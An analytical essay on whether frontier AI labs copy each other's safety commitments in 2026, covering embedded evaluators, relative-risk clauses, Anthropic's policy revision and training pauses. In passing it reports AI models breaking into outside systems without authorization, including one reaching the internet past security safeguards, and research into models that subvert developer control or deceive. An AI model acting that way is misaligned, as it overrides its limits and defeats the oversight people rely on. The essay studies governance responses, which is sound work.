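The most informative cases would be labs under no mandate. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company just below that threshold that sells nothing in Europe and has made no promise to a government can see all the existing frameworks but has no legal reason to write one. If many such companies published frameworks anyway, the natural explanation would be imitation or professional norms, but if they waited until they crossed the threshold, the natural explanation would be the law. However, there may be only a handful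 of these companies, and some will be preparing for a law they expect to face soon.

China offers a partial test. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three Chinese companies that made the Seoul promise has published a framework. But in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, published a framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models shouldn't cross, with detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Like the American frameworks, it ties safeguards to what a model can do.

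The Shanghai laboratory wasn't one of the companies that promised a framework in Seoul, so that deadline can't explain its decision. Copying is plausible, and so is influence from an international circle of safety researchers, since the laboratory recommends some of the same biology tests that American labs use. Government influence can't be ruled out either. Chinese authorities had named weapons and loss of control as AI risks in guidance in September 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies had signed safety commitments that December under a state-backed industry body. The next decisions by companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would be more informative, provided they come before Chinese regulators require a framework.

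## Whether labs match a rival's stronger commitments

On the morning of September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Within hours, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same. Labs rarely admit to copying one another, but Altman's statement came close. It is the clearest case yet of the race to the top that Anthropic has hoped for since 2023. Both companies have since signed up evaluators, so we can also compare OpenAI's promise with what it did.

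### The statements of September 12

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps toward slowing AI development. First, every lab would take in "embedded evaluators". Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, but did so immediately and without waiting for anyone else.

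Embedded evaluators are outsiders with ongoing, "employee-like access". They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how models behave during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's version included desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

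The heads of three other labs responded that day. The times in the table come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | On a slower pace | On embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Called for it | Committed Anthropic to them |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | No commitment |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed | Said OpenAI would do the same |
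| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction "correct" | No commitment; said the details needed work |

All four labs endorsed a slower pace, but only OpenAI adopted the specific measure. The endorsements required very little of the labs because, as Berkowitz pointed out, it was not yet clear whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant.

Altman's pledge is better evidence of imitation than anything in the safety frameworks. He named Amodei and committed to the same measure two and a half hours after the essay appeared. OpenAI very probably would not have made this promise that day if Anthropic hadn't.

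But two and a half hours is also too short for a company to think through a new form of oversight from scratch. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. The day before the essay came out, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI was apparently already moving in this direction, and Amodei's essay determined the timing and content of its promise.

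### From the pledge to the first evaluators

Both labs already had some outside testing before the September pledge. OpenAI had supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In early 2026, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That access included the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The September pledge added that evaluators would work inside the company and could follow up on what they found there.

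Anthropic took about a month to begin. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. The six-person METR team had company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

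OpenAI took about two months. On September 22 it published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organizations:

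- **Apollo Research** is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for what it does. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
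- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

Unlike the others, Goodfire produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| Arrangement | Team and length | Access | Publication |
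|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | "Employee-like", including internal tools | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
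| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents | One report, which OpenAI sees first; no results about models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI has not matched the central promise of employee-like access. The best evidence comes from Transluce, one of its own assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as more than outside evaluators have generally had, but "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

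Limits on conversations with staff are a particular weakness, because employees often know which questions outsiders have failed to ask. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

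OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. Some of the terms are fairly strong. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can bypass OpenAI's executives and go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report.

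Two months earlier, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate disagreements. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce provides such a way to escalate disagreements, but its assessments last six weeks or four months, so they are not continuous.

Anthropic's own program also restricts what evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers how the redactions affected those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, but it means that competition limits disclosure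 even at the lab that proposed the arrangement, and that rivals can copy the arrangement without learning much from its results.

The two labs' publication rules are similar. Both labs can have confidential material removed, and evaluators at both can disclose the effect of the removals. Imitation could explain this, but so could the influence of the evaluators, who had their own standards before they signed. METR works at both companies and has a published approach to transparency. Transluce will report its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limitations publicly an essential part of the agreement. This is a form of normative pressure, since the same few organizations are negotiating with every lab that wants a credible evaluator.

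Hassabis and Musk made no pledge of this kind on September 12. Google and Musk later signed a White House agreement that calls for outside auditors or evaluators, which is a looser requirement.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

On November 30, Amodei announced two further measures. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January. It would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to prevent a cycle in which each model quickly builds a better one without human guidance. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay later that day.

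This time OpenAI echoed the concern but did not adopt the measures. According to Lotz, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Such limits would need other companies or a government to take part, whereas OpenAI could have announced a waiting period on its own the same afternoon, as it had done with evaluators in September.

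OpenAI had delayed training before Anthropic did. It held back its most powerful models earlier in the year, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example, although Amodei stressed that his company's decision was proactive and not prompted by a security incident.

The difference between September and November could be that a waiting period burdens a lab more than hosting an evaluator does. An evaluator needs a desk, some computing power and staff time. A waiting period delays research that a lab is counting on to stay competitive, and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic has kept its own waiting period short. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a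 much stronger model helps build the next one, at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. OpenAI might still adopt a waiting period. Less than a week had passed by December 5, and the company took two months to turn its September pledge into signed agreements.

### A promise to match, and a practice to copy

The 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to try to match a rival's better safeguards. If every lab made the same commitment, one lab's improvement would raise the standard for all of them.

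However, the clause has a condition about how burdensome a safeguard would be, which limits its effect. Anthropic would have little excuse for ignoring an easy improvement at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but it might adopt one even without the clause. The clause would make the most difference for burdensome safeguards, but the condition could allow Anthropic not to match those. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether a rival's safeguard is better and how burdensome matching it would be. OpenAI's response to the waiting period suggests that it follows an unwritten version of the same condition, though it hasn't promised to match rivals.

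The same policy introduced two practices that rivals could copy: Risk Reports, in which Anthropic regularly sets out its case that the danger from its models is low, and a roadmap of planned safety work. The reports give outsiders specific claims to dispute. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the report similarly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

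There is no clear evidence yet that a rival has adopted either practice. OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, are comparable, and OpenAI describes the embedded assessments as complementing them. But engineers in other industries were writing safety cases long before Anthropic existed, so OpenAI could have got the idea from many places. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* also examined whole companies rather than individual models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals. A lab could take part without writing anything like Anthropic's report.

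Risk Reports are a better test of the race to the top than embedded evaluators are, because no dramatic event pushed every lab toward them at once. If rivals start publishing them when no law or agreement requires it, imitation will be the most natural explanation.

### How a good practice is supposed to spread

Amodei thinks the race to the top works partly through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote in his second essay that after a few candidates have done so, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He reported a similar but less regular effect with customers and the media. He also thinks the leading company can influence the others more strongly.

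This is competition for staff rather than mimetic pressure, because a lab copies what it knows recruits want. SignalFire's figures on engineers leaving OpenAI for Anthropic fit Amodei's account, since those departures would give OpenAI good reason to care what candidates told it. However, he didn't name the practices or companies, and he is describing the success of his own strategy.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever the company is known for, which could lead rivals to overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits. His more basic objection is that Anthropic can lead on safety only by staying near the front in capability, so it encourages rivals to race on both.

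Recruitment losses can't explain what happened on September 12, because the two and a half hours between 10 a.m. and 12:30 p.m. were too short for candidates to turn down jobs at OpenAI over embedded evaluators. Altman might have anticipated such losses, or he might have worried about the next day's headlines, which would affect the company much sooner.

### Other reasons for OpenAI to act

Both labs had been through the same alarming events that summer. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down were the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and how much AI had begun to speed up AI research. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases of its own in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorization, and that Meta had also disclosed an incident.

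These incidents gave labs a reason to adopt embedded evaluators in particular. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Two labs that had thought hard about the summer's events might well have decided independently to use embedded evaluators.

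The incidents can explain why OpenAI was ready to accept the idea, but not why it acted two and a half hours after Anthropic. If they were the whole explanation, OpenAI should have gone first, since Amodei judged OpenAI's incident the most severe.

The pressure increased in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). This criticism gave both companies the same reason to announce something soon.

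The labs were also under pressure from Congress. Fifty-one days before the midterm elections, Berkowitz reported that legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. This would explain why all four labs endorsed a slower pace, but not why only Altman adopted the specific measure, since they all faced the same Congress.

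Others suspected a publicity exercise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it was all a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Publicity explains a pledge made on social media well, but it explains what came later less well, because a company that wanted only good press would be unlikely to let METR choose what to investigate within its largest training run.

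By the time OpenAI signed its agreements, it had another reason to. On September 29, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called its terms simple: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump considered the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

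The accord came too late to explain Altman's pledge, but it may explain the form of OpenAI's program. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention what Altman had said on September 12. An outside evaluator with narrow access satisfies the accord but not the pledge. Anthropic's October announcement cited both the accord and the pledge.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If those meetings lead to a permanent standards body, imitation will be harder to detect, because labs that negotiate a standard together will adopt it at about the same time. If similar talks took place earlier, they would also help explain how Altman could respond so quickly in September. The accord's fourth layer could matter even more for lab governance. Only OpenAI currently has a board-level committee that can stop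 a release, and if the other signatories also set up independent committees, the labs' boards would become more alike at a government's request.

Amodei doesn't seem to have expected imitation to be enough. In the essay that announced Anthropic's commitment, he called on governments to require the other labs to match it.

### When matching becomes an agreement

On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the labs' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

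In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade, but a company may copy a rival on its own initiative. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs claiming conspiracy must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel behavior. Judges therefore face much the same problem Manski described, of working out why members of a group behave alike. They often look for evidence of agreement in behavior that would make no business sense for a company acting alone.

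By that standard, the two measures the labs supported in September differ. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, so a simultaneous slowdown looks more like the product of an agreement. OpenAI could let in evaluators whatever Anthropic did, and doing so wouldn't reduce what customers can buy. The measure OpenAI actually copied therefore carries less legal risk.

Amodei's essay asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety without breaking the law. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Constantin noted that the European Union couldn't grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Without legal protection, labs have a reason to make unilateral promises in public and hope that others follow. This may be part of why the race to the top takes place on personal websites and social media.

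The lawsuit could also make imitation harder to study, because a company accused of conspiring with its rivals has good reason not to describe its policies as a response to theirs. That might be why OpenAI credited the White House in November and didn't mention Altman's promise to do the same as Anthropic, though it may also have left out the promise because it hadn't fully kept it.

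## Whether one lab's retreat weakens the others

A lab can copy a rival's weaker safeguards as well as its stronger ones. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. If the other labs had frameworks mainly because Anthropic did, they should have loosened theirs soon afterwards, but there is little sign that they did. Google tightened its framework in April, and OpenAI paused some of its training in August.

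However, several labs had already included relative-risk clauses in their frameworks, which let a lab loosen its own safeguards in light of a rival's weaker ones. The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one lab achieve less if people can get the same dangerous help from a competitor's model.

### What the relative-risk clauses permit

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it could imagine a "substantial loosening" of its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, AI would have to be useful for stopping the catastrophe, and Anthropic would have to consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. A rival's weaker safeguards alone would not have been enough. Anthropic also refused to count other companies' language models when judging how much danger its own added, to avoid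 a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024 with a new footnote, which it kept in version 2.2. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, quotes the footnote. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act, but it set no limit on how far it could lower its safeguards.

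OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause with tighter conditions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards against a type of risk if another developer has a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and lacks comparable safeguards. It must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast isn't enough. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

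OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether an OpenAI model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI does not attach the same three conditions to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could affect a release without OpenAI announcing it.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework treats rivals' safeguards as an ordinary consideration rather than an exception. Google reasons that if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google can also judge its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Neither passage requires Google to keep stronger safeguards than its rivals or to announce that it relied on the comparison.

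Anthropic widened its clause six months before OpenAI published its own, and OpenAI's staff had very likely seen it. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy, which contained the clause. In another footnote, it credited Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But METR had suggested this kind of exception to every lab in 2023, so Anthropic and OpenAI may both have taken the idea from METR. If OpenAI copied Anthropic's clause, it also made it stricter.

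### An example with three labs

A hypothetical case shows how much the conditions matter. Three labs have equally dangerous models and protect them at safeguard level 3, on an invented scale where higher is safer. One lab drops to level 2. The table shows how far each clause would then let the other two lower their safeguards, assuming they meet its other conditions.

| Clause | What triggers it | Lowest level for the other two labs |
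|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as one caused by a rogue state | 3 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | No stated limit |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival has confirmed dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards | Just above 2 |
| Google, April 2026 (security) | Similar models have weaker security | 2, if Google relies on matching them |

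If the other two labs matched the weakest one, they would fall to 2 and stop there. Anthropic's 2024 clause has no such stopping point. A lab could use it to fall to 1.5, another could cite that lab and fall to 1, and each step down would help justify the next.

OpenAI's rule would prevent this. If the other two labs both followed it and fell to 2.2, neither could use the other as a reason to go lower, because each would have to stay above 2.2. If safeguards came only in whole levels, neither could fall at all, since the lowest level above 2 is 3. But the rule only limits how close a lab can get to the weakest one. If that lab later dropped to 1, the others could fall to 1.2.

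In practice, no single number measures how strong a lab's safeguards are. Labs keep many of their security measures secret, so OpenAI might struggle to confirm that a rival's protections are weaker than its own, or to prove to outsiders that its own are still stronger.

The reasoning behind these clauses also works better for some risks than for others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one badly protected model, so a second may add little danger. But when the risk is that a model escapes its developer's control, each lab's model is a separate danger. If each of three labs ran an independent 1 percent risk of this, the chance of at least one escape would be about 3 percent, so each lab would add about as much risk as if it were the only one.

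Google's framework partly reflects this difference. Google considers rivals' safeguards when it decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, but does not list them as a factor in the corresponding decision about models that speed up or automate AI research. Its rule on matching security covers both kinds of model. Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's clause apply to every dangerous capability for which the company has a threshold.

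### Anthropic's revision of February 24, 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under that policy, if Anthropic could not yet properly secure a dangerous model, it would compare any new model in training with that one and pause training if the new model became equally capable.

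Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping at least its current protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It will also publish a safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

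The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. They call for a developer to make a "strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For the most capable models, Anthropic expects this to require roughly Security Level 4 on the research organization RAND's scale, a level meant to stop even state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights. Under its old policy, Anthropic presented this kind of security as its own obligation.

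Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

This matters even if every lab behaves well. Suppose the next generation of models requires level 4 on the invented scale, and all three labs follow the same rule. Under the old rule, they would all start at 4 and stay there unless a lab dropped out, whereas the new rule could leave them all at 3 indefinitely, each waiting for evidence that the others had reached 4.

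But the new policy is firmer in one respect. The 2024 footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival's were weaker, while Anthropic now promises to keep its existing weapons protections whatever rivals do. If every lab kept the same promise, one lab's retreat would not lead the others to weaken the weapons protections they already have.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If even one of those competitors can't show this, the second commitment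 does not apply. The matching clause, which covers better safeguards at a single rival, does not commit Anthropic to a delay.

The revision also raised the threshold for automated AI research. Previously, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic replaced this threshold and a higher one with a single threshold, broadly a model that doubles the pace of AI progress, and no longer commits to making such a case. It also added a category for sabotage by AI models and removed nuclear and radiological weapons, without explaining why.

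Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies create. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. The trust previously received reports on Anthropic's models but did not have to approve them, so the revision that weakened the company's promises also gave the trust a new power.

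### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main justification was that one company can't control the overall risk. If it paused while others went ahead, it wrote, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and more careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic acted on what it expected other labs to do later. It was not copying a rival's retreat, and it did not claim that any rival had triggered its own clause.

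Its other reasons were that its tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that the higher levels of its policy might be impossible to meet alone. For example, RAND considers its own strictest standard, Security Level 5, "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

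Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he considered whether Anthropic was sending a "race-to-the-bottom" signal by being the first company to abandon such a promise openly. He thought the promise had little value, because a company that made it only to look good would drop it as soon as it became burdensome, and at a company that took it seriously, it could distort how staff judged risk.

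Karnofsky said he had seen this distortion at Anthropic. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that a model would cross one of the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build strong enough protections in that time without pausing, or nearly pausing, potentially for years. Staff were therefore under enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold, although he didn't think they had made any unreasonable decisions.

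Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that paused because of such ambiguous evidence would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm, and that some competitors would see the pause as an opportunity.

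He thought that breaking the promise at the last possible moment would have sent other labs a much worse signal than revising it early.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside the company is valuable because outsiders couldn't have observed it. But he isn't a neutral judge, since he works for Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. His argument also has the awkward implication that a rule that places no burden on a company creates no pressure to misjudge a model, but can't stop the company from doing anything either.

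Karnofsky hoped that other companies would adopt policies similar to Anthropic's. A rival that gave up its own promise to pause and started publishing Risk Reports would be following Anthropic as he wanted, and it would be hard to say whether the industry had become more or less careful.

Critics were most upset about the broken commitment. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned included a promise not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. He also notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. Karnofsky had expected some people to be upset. In his post, published the day the new policy came out, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

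This loss of trust could weaken other labs' frameworks even if nobody edits them. If the lab best known for its promises can withdraw one before it becomes hard to keep, employees, customers and governments have less reason to believe similar promises from OpenAI or Google.

Williams and Freund's first reaction was also negative, but they came to see the change more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Even so, they thought a pause would have been a credible warning in a way that a worrying report would not. They suggested that Anthropic could still have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of more capable models. They added that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

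They worried that other companies would use the revision as "an excuse to weaken their commitments" without adding reports or roadmaps of their own.

### What the other labs did next

Google published a new version of its framework on April 17, less than eight weeks after Anthropic's revision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, judges the new version an improvement overall. Google added two "Tracked Capability Levels", which lead it to assess and reduce some risks before they become severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers models that can understand their situation and hide their actions well enough to undermine human control.

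Google also raised its recommended security for models that people could misuse. The earlier standard was RAND's Security Level 2. The new one is still well below Level 4, but it adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals or other groups outside government, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock monitoring.

Google's framework links to Anthropic's page of policy updates but does not cite the February revision as a reason for any change. Google probably began work on version 3.1 before it could have read Anthropic's new policy, so the improvement isn't strong evidence that Google considered following Anthropic and decided against it. It does show that Google was still willing to tighten its framework several weeks after Anthropic had loosened its own. Google had also not adopted Risk Reports, the part of Anthropic's revision that strengthened its policy.

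The two companies do agree about the strictest security. Google recommends Level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but insists that the whole field must adopt it, and Anthropic now takes a similar position. The GovAI review does not list this position among Google's changes, which suggests that Google already held it. If so, Anthropic moved toward Google.

OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence against a general retreat. In August 2026 it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity also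 stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI paused some of its work when a model approached one of the company's own thresholds. Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause is at least a partial counterexample, though its significance is debatable because the rest of the company's work continued. OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face break-in, although it said its new measures were not simply a reaction to that incident.

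At the same time, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Anthropic had revised its policy at a similar point, before its models reached the levels where the old requirements would have become very expensive. OpenAI could use its revision to specify the missing safeguards or to loosen the thresholds. The measures it announced in August were stricter, including more monitoring during development and earlier security safeguards. But it also dissolved its Preparedness team that month, which makes its intentions harder to judge.

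Meta also replaced its framework in April 2026. Its new commitment to publish a report with each frontier model resembles the reporting part of Anthropic's revision, but California's law gave every large lab a reason to explain its decisions. The commitment is not evidence that Meta lowered its safeguards or was responding to Anthropic.

Anthropic's 2026 revision could not have caused SpaceXAI's best-documented retreat, because the lab, then called xAI, had weakened its draft by August 2025. Google DeepMind's vaguer wording, from September 2025, also came before the revision. Both labs therefore weakened parts of their frameworks while Anthropic's promise to pause was still in force.

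An earlier and smaller retreat by Anthropic fits imitation better. In October 2024 it extended its testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left staff too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped its sixfold safety buffer, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine exactly how large a buffer should be. Google DeepMind probably based its testing schedule on Anthropic's, and later dropped at least part of its own. It did so no earlier than February 2025, when it published its first revision, so the timing is consistent with copying, but DeepMind may simply have run into the same practical problems.

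The evidence since February 2026 covers only about nine months. Anthropic kept its existing protections and gave up promises about future models, so a rival that followed its example might do so only when its own models became more dangerous. Regulation may also have discouraged the labs from weakening their commitments. California makes them publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, and companies that signed the safety chapter of the European code agreed to go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. Google and OpenAI may also have had less need to retreat, since their frameworks already allowed them to take a rival's weaker safeguards into account.

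Anthropic's own conduct shows that a lab can pause without having promised to. In version 3.1 of its policy, published on April 2, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its formal commitments do not cover. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model, although none of its published rules required it to.

### Rules on military use

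The labs' rules on military use did all move in the same direction, with four labs relaxing theirs within about thirteen months. These rules are mostly in usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model, rather than in safety frameworks. Management can change them as easily as it can change the frameworks.

| Lab | Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 10, 2024 | Removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept one on developing weapons | Clearer rules; some national security work fits its mission |
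| Anthropic | June 2024 | Let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence; kept its ban on designing weapons | Beneficial government uses |
| Meta | November 4, 2024 | Let US defense agencies and their contractors use its Llama models | Keeping American open models ahead of China's |
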